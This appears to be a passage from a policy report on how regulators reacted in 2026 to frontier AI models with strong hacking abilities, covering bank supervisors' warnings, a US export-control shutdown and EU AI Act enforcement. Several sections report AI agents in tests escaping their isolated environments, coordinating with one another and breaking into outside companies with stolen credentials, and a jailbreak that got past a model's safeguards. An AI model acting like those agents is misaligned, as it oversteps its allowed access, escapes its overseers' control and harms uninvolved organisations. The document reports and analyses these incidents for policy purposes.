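Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, met bank executives at the Treasury on the day of the announcement. They had summoned the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, among others. Many of the executives were already in Washington for a meeting of their lobbying group, so the officials could assemble them at short notice.

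The American meeting was private but publicly known by 10 April. That day the Bank of Canada met its country's major lenders, and the press reported that the Bank of England planned to do the same. If the British meeting took place within days, three jurisdictions had acted in parallel well before Japan's minister described a similar meeting on day 17. Without the date of the British meeting, the start of parallel action can only be placed at day 17 or earlier.

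A meeting is quick because nobody has to agree on a text. It also lets officials ask questions before they know what to recommend. But it reaches only the firms that attend, and every bank that US officials summoned was large enough for regulators to class it as important to the whole financial system.

Representatives of FSB members discussed Mythos Preview on 15 April, during the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank. "There is no immediate cyber attack, there is no immediate crisis," said Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada and chair of the FSB committee that monitors risks, according to Claims Journal. He also said that AI was changing the landscape and that officials had work to do. The FSB began gathering information from its members to share among them. Some members worried that financial systems outside the United States had little access to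 the model, so many supervisors were about to warn banks about a model they could not examine.

AI-powered attacks were not yet at the top of the agenda. According to an FSB (2026) summary, the board's chair, Andrew Bailey, singled out three areas for closer monitoring in his April letter to the G20: government bond markets, asset prices and private credit.

### What national supervisors asked for

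South Africa's Prudential Authority, part of the central bank, was the first of these supervisors to write to its financial sector about frontier AI. Its 24 April warning covered continuous monitoring of cyber risks and the duties of boards and senior managers.

Most of the Australian letter of 30 April was about how large banks, insurers and pension funds were managing their own use of AI, which APRA had studied in late 2025 (APRA, 2026). One paragraph discusses the threat from models "such as Anthropic Mythos". APRA had very likely planned the letter before the announcement and added that paragraph afterwards. ASIC's open letter of 8 May was about the new threat itself, so day 31 is a better measure of how quickly Australia responded.

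The Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, issued Britain's statement on 15 May. In the FCA text, the authorities tell firms that they "need to take action". Firms should be able to repair flaws faster and in larger numbers, track the outside software they depend on, and recover quickly from an attack. They should also consider automated defences that can keep up with automated attacks. The authorities add in a footnote that they did not intend to introduce new expectations.

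New York's financial regulator also said it was not creating new legal requirements. The first of its two letters of 21 May lists precautions for any period of heightened cyber threat, such as testing backups and closing unused network connections. In the second, the regulator applies them to frontier AI and asks firms to map their dependence on outside suppliers and reconsider how quickly they repair flaws. In *NYDFS Issues Two Industry Letters on Responding to a Heightened Cybersecurity Threat* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown nevertheless told companies to expect the recommendations to influence supervision and enforcement.

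The New York regulator described models with these capabilities as "not yet broadly available", although OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the public four weeks earlier. The regulator named no model and may have meant only models without safeguards, but a bank that took the phrase literally would have overestimated how much time it had.

At a meeting on 24 April, Satsuki Katayama, Japan's minister responsible for finance, called for faster repairs and better preparation for attacks. The joint written request of 22 May, 28 days later, turned these aims into short-term measures. In a circular of 2 June, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority told banks to review their defences on the assumption that AI lets attackers work at the speed and scale of machines. It also set up a task force to share intelligence about threats. Singapore's supervisor took a similar step with its banking association on day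 112.

Elsewhere in Europe, supervisors began with questions and inspections. The EU's securities regulator was asking firms about their cyber defences by 27 April, day 20, according to Insurance Journal's *Europe's Markets Watchdog Warns Cyber Threats Are Growing* (2026). On 12 May the president of BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, reported a new division for "IT spotlight" inspections, which take much less time than a full review but do more to test a bank's defences than a letter can.

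Supervisory warnings became parallel action on day 38 if only written warnings count. Britain became the third jurisdiction to issue one that day, after South Africa and Australia, unless Canada's undated bulletin came out before Britain's statement. If Katayama's spoken call for faster repairs also counts, Australia was the third jurisdiction, on day 23.

### The joint texts

Britain's three authorities had issued a joint statement on day 38, but financial authorities from several countries did not issue a shared text until day 42. In a long communiqué that also covered Ukraine, critical minerals and tax, the G7 (2026) devoted one sentence to frontier AI. The G7 Cyber Expert Group would map the risks and opportunities, share information where appropriate and identify good practice "in light of the recent developments regarding frontier AI models". The G7 had not yet told banks to take any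 action.

In June the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies warned jointly that frontier AI would transform attack and defence within months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*.

The ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) made the fullest argument for why the danger might be systemic, meaning that it could threaten many institutions at once. The argument starts with how rarely people used to find serious software flaws. The finder often gave the software's maker 90 days to prepare a repair, and experts needed days or weeks to write a program to exploit the flaw. Frontier models can now write one in minutes or hours, and they will probably find many more flaws.

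Banks rank software patches by urgency and test them before installation, because a faulty patch can stop payments just as an attack can. If too many urgent patches arrive at once, a bank has to choose between leaving some flaws open and testing less. Because banks share much of their software and many suppliers, they may all face this choice in the same week.

The ESRB expected AI to strengthen defenders too, but only gradually over the next few years. It thought attackers would have the advantage in the meantime. It also worried about smaller institutions, which cannot easily afford the necessary specialists, and about Europe's dependence on foreign AI companies.

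The ESRB chose to issue a general warning, which is legally weaker than a recommendation because it does not oblige anyone to respond. The ECB's letter of 7 July had more force. It asked the large banks that the ECB supervises directly to assess the threat without delay and to produce a plan with concrete measures by 31 October (day 207). No other warning in the table is known to have given every large bank in a group of countries a deadline for a written plan.

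The three EU authorities that supervise banking, insurance and securities markets supported the ESRB in a press release, according to *ESRB*, a summary by the law firm CMS.

The ESRB probably took 79 days more because of its calendar than because of disagreement. Its board reviews risks every quarter. It rated systemic cyber risk as "elevated" in March and "severe" in June, according to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). June was therefore apparently its first regular opportunity after the announcement. Publication took another 12 days.

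The FSB chair's letter also followed the G20 calendar. Bailey dated it 28 August, and the FSB published it on 31 August, the first day of a G20 meeting in North Carolina. Frontier AI now had a prominent place in the letter. Bailey warned that it could change "the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" and that attacks could undermine confidence across the financial system. He wanted firms to be able to rebuild their systems from "bare metal", meaning on empty machines, after an attacker has destroyed everything. He also asked governments to make the safe release of AI models a priority.

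The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* presented AI cyber risk as the most immediate concern facing global finance. The FSB's (2026) summary suggests a narrower meaning, that the effect on cyber risk is the most immediate danger from frontier AI. It turns to frontier AI after discussing the Middle East conflict, government debt, private credit and high share prices. The summary is still a marked change from April, but Bailey had not clearly ranked AI above a market crash.

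The letter was also Bailey's own and came just under five months after the announcement. In June, the FSB as a body had published draft practices for financial firms' use of AI. According to Crisanto and colleagues, one proposal was that repairs should keep pace as AI shortens the time attackers need to exploit a flaw. But the draft was a consultation document, and the FSB is not known to have adopted a final standard in response to Mythos Preview by day 146.

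### Existing rules, shorter deadlines

Crisanto and colleagues work at or with the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel. In September they compared the responses of authorities in eleven jurisdictions, counting Germany and Spain separately from the EU. Their main finding is that these authorities reinforced existing rules on cyber risk rather than creating new ones for AI. The authorities wanted firms to do familiar tasks much faster, especially repairing flaws, informing boards and restoring services after an attack.

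The finding fits the documents. Britain and New York said explicitly that they were not introducing new requirements, and APRA said it was not proposing any "at this stage". The finding should be treated with some caution as a global picture, because the comparison covers only selected authorities, omits China and India, and was informed by comments from the authorities it covers.

Relying on existing rules was practical for supervisors because a new rule usually requires consultation and time for firms to prepare, whereas a supervisor can reinterpret a general duty in a letter. The EU's law on digital resilience already requires financial firms to manage cyber risks, and APRA writes its rules to apply to any technology. Rules that international bodies agreed before 2026 also help to explain why the warnings are so similar. Supervisors in Pretoria and London could give much the same advice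 without negotiating with each other.

This also means that banks could face new demands without new rules. A supervisor could become dissatisfied with a bank that repaired serious flaws once a month, although the rule had not changed. In British guidance, a group of firms and authorities expected repair times to fall from weeks to days, and in some cases hours.

It is less clear whether the existing rules are enough. Crisanto and colleagues call the existing standards a solid foundation, while the ESRB wrote that no fully effective framework exists for a permanent rise in systemic cyber risk. These views are partly compatible, since a bank can follow every rule and still depend on a supplier that is slow to fix its product. But they lead to different policies. If the foundation is solid, supervisors mainly have to check that firms are keeping up. Otherwise, governments also need to deal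 with AI developers, software makers and the volunteers who maintain free software, whom bank supervisors do not control.

Figures from before Mythos Preview support the more pessimistic view. According to a Verizon report that Crisanto and colleagues cite, organisations fully repaired only 26% of the critical flaws identified by CISA in 2025, down from 38% the year before. Supervisors were asking for faster repairs while organisations were falling further behind. In September the FCA reviewed several British firms and found that the pace of discovering flaws was increasing faster than firms' ability to respond.

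### What the United States did next

The United States called in its banks first, but by late May it had set no formal federal expectations for how they should deal with AI-powered attacks. The letters from New York State were not binding.

In a speech on 1 May (day 24), Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called for regular communication with banks of all sizes. On 4 June she told Congress that frontier models had dramatically accelerated the discovery of flaws in critical infrastructure, including banking. In September, Crisanto and colleagues' comparison still listed these as the only American supervisory responses, while for Australia it listed two letters, a speech and a series of meetings with industry.

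The formal federal documents of those months mostly concerned a different problem, the risks of banks' own use of AI. On 17 April the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced its guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a faulty calculation, for example about who will repay a loan. The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC also planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of newer AI. They had not yet issued the request in May, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

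By September, critics wanted more. Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that the agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) from their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction. Harker (2026) noted in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that recent federal guidance had stopped short of rules, but argued that examiners already had tools they could use.

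The OCC (2026) has also written a framework to help examiners judge banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence". Cybersecurity is one of the framework's 16 components. The framework covers banks' own AI, whereas the letters from Australia, Britain and Hong Kong told banks how to prepare for AI used by others.

On 16 July, day 100, the three federal agencies jointly said their examiners would use stricter procedures for highly sensitive information, such as reading it at the bank instead of copying it to government systems (Federal Reserve, *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information*, 2026). With fewer copies, an attacker could steal less from a regulator. It is uncertain whether Mythos Preview prompted the change.

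The White House separately issued an executive order in June that created a clearing house, Gold Eagle, to coordinate the discovery, checking and repair of flaws across critical infrastructure. The order also gave eligible operators, including banks, wider access to government security tools. Such practical help may be more useful to a small bank than another letter.

On 29 September, day 175, Bowman said that bank boards and managers should actively prevent cyber incidents, but that supervision should depend on a bank's size and complexity (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). In October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, citing the threat from AI, asked regulators to scrap recent policies that made it harder for examiners to criticise banks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). On 13 October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears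 Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported from six unnamed sources that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks.

There are two plausible reasons why federal agencies sent no letter. Officials may have thought they had already warned the most important banks in person, though that would not have helped the thousands of American banks whose chief executives were not at the Treasury on 7 April. Or they may have held back because the agencies were trying to reduce written demands on banks in general, as the policies criticised in October suggest.

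The same US bank regulators responded differently to the Heartbleed flaw in 2014. On 10 April, three days after the flaw became public, they issued a notice through their shared council, the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, telling every bank they supervised, whatever its size, to install the patch.

The Heartbleed notice was much easier to write because the bug had a known cause, an available fix and a short list of things to do. In April 2026, supervisors would have had to tell firms something like "fix everything faster". But the lack of a fix can explain only a delay, because supervisors in South Africa, Australia and Britain had none to recommend either, and all three wrote to their firms within 38 days.

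### Was the alarm overstated?

Sceptics had a reasonable case. One of their main arguments, included in Epoch AI's examination of the public evidence, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, was that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and its public release caused no catastrophe. Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, pointed out that the AI Security Institute could not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Others noted that an intruder who finds a flaw still has to choose a target, get in and stay hidden, and that many intruders break in through weak logins or old, unrepaired flaws.

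Critics also accused Anthropic of spreading fear to attract attention to its products. The *Financial Times* reportedly counted 336 uses of the word "risk" by Anthropic in 2026, against 30 by OpenAI. The count is weak evidence, because a company that sincerely thought its product dangerous would also use the word often. Doubts about Anthropic's motives are a good reason to prefer outside tests to the company's own, and the AI Security Institute found a large improvement in its tests.

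The comparison with GPT-5.5 is weaker than it first appears. It shows that Anthropic was not the only company that could build such a model, but a supervisor has more to worry about with two such companies than with one. The absence of a disaster in the first weeks is also weak evidence about what would happen once people could use such models without safeguards.

The strongest counterevidence came from an OpenAI test that went wrong in July. The company had asked an AI agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, to solve a set of hacking exercises. The agent instead exploited an unknown flaw to reach the internet, guessed that the company Hugging Face might have the answers, and used stolen credentials and other flaws to run its own code on Hugging Face's systems. This showed that skills models have in simulations can work against a real company. But OpenAI had turned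 off the usual safeguards and supplied a great deal of computing power, so the episode is weaker evidence of what a criminal could do with a product on sale.

By the end of August software makers were publishing more patches, but The Record reported that nobody had observed widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws. The PHP flaws of October followed the same pattern in their first week. Macklem's judgement in April that there was no immediate crisis held up well.

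On this evidence, the warnings were better founded than the most dramatic language around them. Most of what supervisors asked for would have been worth doing even if Anthropic had never built Mythos Preview. In the Verizon report, unpatched software had already become the most common way into an organisation, accounting for 31% of breaches, while stolen credentials had fallen to 13%. The ESRB's claim of a "severe" threat to the whole financial system is less well supported. The ESRB acknowledged in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that there was little data on how these models perform in the real world, and it illustrated the systemic danger with hypothetical scenarios.

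Sceptics and supervisors both have reason to watch how soon similar capabilities reach people whom no company can supervise. In July the AI Security Institute estimated that the best freely downloadable models, whose safeguards users can remove, were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber skills. Counting from 7 April, that lag would put a free equivalent of Mythos Preview between early August and early November. Bailey's letter to the G20 was published after that period began, and the ECB's deadline for its banks' plans fell a week before it ended. A free equivalent may take longer, because the institute was unsure whether free models would repeat so large a jump, and those it tested in July had stalled at step 11 of the 32-step attack.

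## Export controls, access to AI models and investigations of their developers

Many of the supervisors who warned banks about Claude Mythos Preview could not test it. Anthropic does not publish its models the way open-source projects such as PHP publish their code, so a foreign authority needs the company's permission to examine one. It can lose that permission suddenly if the US government objects.

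Only the government of the country where a developer is based can therefore cut off a model everywhere at once. The EU can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, but it cannot make an American company keep supplying a model that the US government has restricted. The ESRB counts only one prominent developer headquartered in the EU, Mistral in France. Most of the others are American, and some are Chinese.

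### Who could use the Mythos models

Anthropic shared Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Early partners included Microsoft, Google, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia. OpenAI ran a similar programme. According to the ESRB, neither company initially gave access to anyone in the EU. International bodies also had to ask for access. On 20 May, day 43, the FSB said it would welcome talks with AI developers, after a report that it planned to approach Anthropic (Figueiredo and Gerace, 2026, *Global banking watchdog wants broad AI sector engagement*).

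Access was valuable for defence as well as for testing. By early June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, after several weeks of work with the US government and others. Crisanto and colleagues list NATO, the payments network Swift and ENISA among those with access, but some EU member states still had none.

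| Date in 2026 | Day | Decision | Who had access afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | About 50 partners, mainly American |
| 2 June | 56 | Anthropic expands Project Glasswing | About 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | 63 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public for Fable 5; a few Glasswing partners for Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | 66 | US government restricts both new models | No customers |
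| 26 June | 80 | US government partly relaxes the restriction | About 100 vetted US organisations, for Mythos 5 only |
| 30 June | 84 | US government lifts the restriction | The public worldwide for Fable 5, from 1 July |

### The directive of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards that block requests for help with hacking, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was meant for trusted defenders.

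Three days after the release, at 5:21pm Washington time, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using either model. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

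The letter did not explain the danger in detail. The company later traced the concern to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They had used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives reasons to think the danger was small. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and all eight models the company tested could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models, so the government could repeat the test. The company also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them.

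An export control was an odd tool for this problem. The directive as written left Americans free to use Fable 5, but if the model's safeguards were faulty, an American criminal could have exploited them as easily as a foreign one. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users.

No public evidence shows that the US government consulted any ally before issuing the directive. In its two accounts, Anthropic mentions no foreign government's involvement in the decision. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company "to ensure alignment across the US Government", GovConWire reported. Officials could have consulted allies secretly, but they had only three days to do so after the release. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch and, going by the directive's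 wording, its British staff lost access along with everyone else.

Allies also had to wait longer to get Mythos 5 back. The organisations the government approved on 26 June were all American, and four days later Anthropic was still discussing access for its international partners.

### Losing access as a risk in itself

The ESRB adopted its warning on 25 June, while the ban was in force. In the longer note published in July, it warned that access to the most capable models "cannot be assumed". It thought governments might restrict such models as they once restricted exports of encryption, and might use access to pressure other countries. The note still described Anthropic's latest models as unavailable to Europeans, although the US government had lifted the controls on 30 June.

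Crisanto and colleagues use the term "sovereign access risk" for the risk that one government's decision can disrupt firms in many countries at once. Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, also named loss of access as a risk in itself. A bank that relies on an American model to check its software could lose the tool during an attack, even if its own defences were sound.

The practical loss in June was probably modest, because Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Opus 4.8, which had found the same flaws as Fable 5 in the company's tests. The ESRB considered Project Glasswing "effectively halted", but the directive did not name Mythos Preview. The larger change was in what foreign authorities could expect, because they now had an example of the US government withdrawing a model without notice.

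### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June, ten days before the directive. The order gave the Treasury, working with the defence and cyber agencies, 30 days to set up Gold Eagle, the clearing house for software flaws. Companies take part voluntarily. Gold Eagle is supposed to rank repairs by urgency and stop different teams from searching for the same flaws. This could be useful, since at least four teams found the PHP flaws separately.

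The order also gave CISA 30 days to issue binding directives on defending civilian federal systems. CISA issued Directive 26-04 eight days after the order, so the order was probably one of its causes.

The order set up a two-stage system for testing new AI models. Officials would first design classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to select those partners. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

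None of this gives foreign governments a role. An ally's cyber agency might be chosen as a trusted partner, but the order does not require anyone to consider it.

### Is it a licensing system?

The order states that it does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Critics argue that the government created one anyway. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites two events from the same month, the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the restricted launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would initially release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

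The opposing legal argument is that a president cannot create a licensing system by order alone. Just Security pointed out that the order relies on no existing statute that would permit one, and predicted that courts would quickly block any attempt. But the June directive relied on export control powers, not on the order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known use of its kind in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The government can therefore keep the system voluntary under the order while holding a separate power to punish companies that release a model it dislikes.

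The critics are largely right about these two companies in June 2026. One needed the government's agreement to restore a product, and the other limited a launch at the government's request. Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. However, two cases do not show that every developer needs permission for every advanced model.

An ordinary licensing system would also include published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. That leaves foreign authorities worse off than a formal licensing system would, because they cannot predict which models Washington will restrict or for how long. Anthropic accepts that the government should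 be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

Some critics doubted that safety was the real motive. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic, with which it had argued for almost a year about military uses of Claude. The restricted launch of GPT-5.6 two weeks later is some evidence against this, because it affected a competitor, OpenAI. It does not settle the question, though, because OpenAI received a request rather than an order like Anthropic's.

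### Agents that left their test environments

The EU's own shock began in July, a month after the ban ended, when OpenAI disclosed the test that had resulted in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found each other through a shared store of software packages (Simon, *The Crowd in the Machine*, 2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the intrusion, which lasted several days. Simon relies on an investigation by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which cautioned that their automated analysis might exaggerate how well the agents coordinated. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and could read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

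Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on 23 July and found three intrusions the next day. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July, after checking more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Meta later reported a similar incident.

Day 0 here is 30 July, when both companies' incidents were public. Counting from OpenAI's disclosure would add several days to each figure.

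| European step in 2026 | Days from 30 July |
|---|---|
| Commission's enforcement powers begin (2 August) | 3 |
| Detailed rules on testing models and opening proceedings take effect (10 August) | 11 |
| First reported requests for information, to unnamed developers (by 9 September) | 41 at the latest |
| Commission's scientific advisers hold a special meeting on loss of control (9 October) | 71 |
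| Press reports requests to OpenAI and Anthropic (14 October) | 76 |
| Press reports plans for formal investigations (4 December) | 127 |

The first two steps were not responses to the incidents. The EU had fixed the August start date in the AI Act, which it began drafting years earlier, and the powers happened to take effect three days after Anthropic's disclosure. In June, developers could still decline requests for information and access to models, as Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, explained in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

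Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to demand information, test a model, require a developer to reduce risks and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. But its paper *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) presents informal technical talks as the preferred first step before it uses these powers.

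That preference helps to explain the pace. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, drawing on Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). The Commission was therefore in contact with the companies before day 76.

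The date of the Commission's formal requests is less clear. Virkkunen confirmed a first round by early September without naming the recipients, and said that it left out some developers with whom the Commission was already in close dialogue (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. The Commission asked, among other things, whether the agents had entered any organisation in the EU. In early December it was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could begin that month or be delayed until January, between day 127 and day 185.

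### Does the AI Act cover a failed test?

The AI Act exempts research and generally does not cover the testing of models not yet on the market. Lawyers quoted in October argued that the incidents fell outside the law because they happened during testing.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control among the serious risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, which is reasonable, the Commission would be investigating how a company manages the risks of its models, and the escaped agents would be evidence of poor management.

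The facts of OpenAI's case may also help the Commission. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had begun supplying GPT-5.6 models to selected partners in June. The exemption is harder to claim for a model that customers already have, although a small American preview may not count as putting it on the EU market. No court has decided these questions, and a company facing a fine of 3% of its turnover would have good reason to litigate them.

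If the exemption does cover such tests, the EU could not regulate a model during testing, which is when these incidents occurred. It would have no power over a model being tested in San Francisco, even if the agents then broke into a French company's computers, although it could regulate the same model on sale in Paris. Laws against hacking would still apply, but they were written for people who intend to break in.

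### Speed and agreement

The strongest argument for acting alone is that a jailbreak can spread as fast as a message. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. If the jailbreak had unlocked the model's full hacking ability, consulting 15 governments would have given attackers more time and made a leak more likely. Only the United States could switch the model off for everyone, and it could reverse the decision.

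CISA's SolarWinds order was similarly abrupt, but CISA knew that the software contained malicious code, and it narrowed the order after five days. The Commerce Department took 14 days to make its first exception for Mythos 5, and the published evidence suggests that the jailbreak gave attackers little they could not get from other models. The directive could not cover Kimi K2.7.

Acting alone does not guarantee speed either. The EU is not known to have run its inquiry jointly with any other government, and it still had not opened a formal investigation after four months. Anthropic, by contrast, got a letter without details and had to comply immediately. Much of the difference is procedural. Before the Commission can fine a company, it has to let the company see the file and respond to its preliminary findings, under rules reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings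 Implementing Act*.

The harm to joint action is harder to measure, because no joint warning is known to have failed for lack of access to a model. But governments that sign a joint text have to trust its facts, as the EU's careful wording on SolarWinds showed. An authority that cannot test a model has to take the US government's word that it is dangerous or safe again. Allies that expect to lose access also have more reason to buy from other suppliers, and RANE warned that American restrictions could help Chinese developers sell their models abroad.

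The US government could have reduced these drawbacks without much delay. It could have told allied cyber agencies about the jailbreak on the day it sent the directive, and let the British testers who already knew Fable 5's safeguards check the report. By 26 June it had worked out how to restore Mythos 5 to about 100 vetted organisations. ENISA and NATO had also been through Anthropic's security checks for Project Glasswing, so including them would have been more a political decision than a technical one.

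## International standards and rules after a shock

Financial supervisors could warn banks about Claude Mythos Preview within weeks because existing rules covered cyber risk. When a new technology does not fit existing rules, governments take years to write new ones. After Facebook announced a plan for a digital currency in June 2019, the G7 published a joint report in 121 days and the FSB issued recommendations in 483. American rules for such currencies take effect in January 2027, more than seven and a half years after the announcement.

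### How governments write a common rule

A political body such as the G7 or the G20 usually starts the work by giving a group of experts a mandate. The experts survey the rules each country already has. They then publish a draft for firms and the public to comment on, and revise it before the members approve a final text. Each country then has to turn an FSB or Basel standard into its own laws or regulations.

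The EU can pass one binding law for all its member states, but this is not quicker. The European Commission proposes the law, the European Parliament and the member governments negotiate over it, and firms then get time to prepare. The AI Act and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers how financial firms manage cyber risks, both followed this process.

| Stage | Measured length |
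|---|---|
| Mandate | 3 days for the G7 group on Facebook's currency |
| Stocktake and drafting | 180 days for stablecoins; 363 days for cyber incident reporting |
| Consultation and revision | 178 to 279 days for four FSB drafts, with a median of 181 |
| EU negotiation, from proposal to final law | 811 days for DORA; 1,149 days for the AI Act |
| Preparation before an EU law applies | 765 days for DORA; 415 days for the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, and 780 for the power to enforce them |
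| National adoption of an FSB standard | Unfinished in most countries two years after the final text on stablecoins |

The FSB's consultations are the most predictable stage. Three of the four drafts became final after almost exactly six months, and the fourth took nine. National adoption is the longest stage and the hardest to predict, because it depends on dozens of parliaments and regulators with other priorities.

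Some of this time is useful, because a consultation is one way to collect evidence before a rule becomes hard to change. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments dealing with AI, in which acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

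### Libra

Facebook announced Libra, a planned stablecoin, on 18 June 2019. A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer tries to keep its value steady by linking it to other assets, which for Libra would be bank deposits and government bonds. Stablecoins already existed, but Facebook had more than two billion users. If many of them moved their savings into Libra, central banks could lose some of their influence over their own economies, and a loss of confidence in the coin could cause a run in many countries at once.

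The first steps were as fast as many responses to software flaws. On 21 June, day 3, the governor of the Banque de France announced a G7 task force, according to Central Banking's *De Galhau unveils G7 task force on ‘stablecoins’*. Benoît Cœuré, a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, led it. His *Update from the Chair of the G7 working group on stablecoins* (Cœuré, 2019) gave ministers the group's preliminary findings on day 29, at their meeting in Chantilly, France. The ministers agreed that projects such as Libra "may affect monetary sovereignty" and asked for a final report by October, according to the G7 (2019) summary of the meeting.

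They got it on time. In the G7's *Chair’s Statement on Stablecoins* (2019), dated 17 October, day 121, they welcomed the final report.

The G7 Working Group on Stablecoins' *Investigating the impact of global stablecoins* (2019) lists nine kinds of risk that stablecoins of any size pose, including money laundering and unclear legal claims on the issuer. It adds four for coins that reach global scale, including risks to financial stability and monetary policy. The G7 held that no global stablecoin should begin operating until its developers had adequately addressed these risks.

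This was an analysis and a political position, not a standard. Cœuré said in *Interview with Bloomberg* that the plan was to "pass the baton" to the FSB. A new FSB group would first find out how countries intended to deal with stablecoins. The FSB planned to publish a draft in April 2020 and a final report in July.

The FSB published the draft on 14 April 2020, as planned. The final version, *Regulation, supervision and oversight of “global stablecoin” arrangements* (2020), appeared on 13 October, day 483, three months late in a year when the pandemic occupied most of the governments involved. The FSB kept its ten recommendations broad so that countries could fit them into different legal systems.

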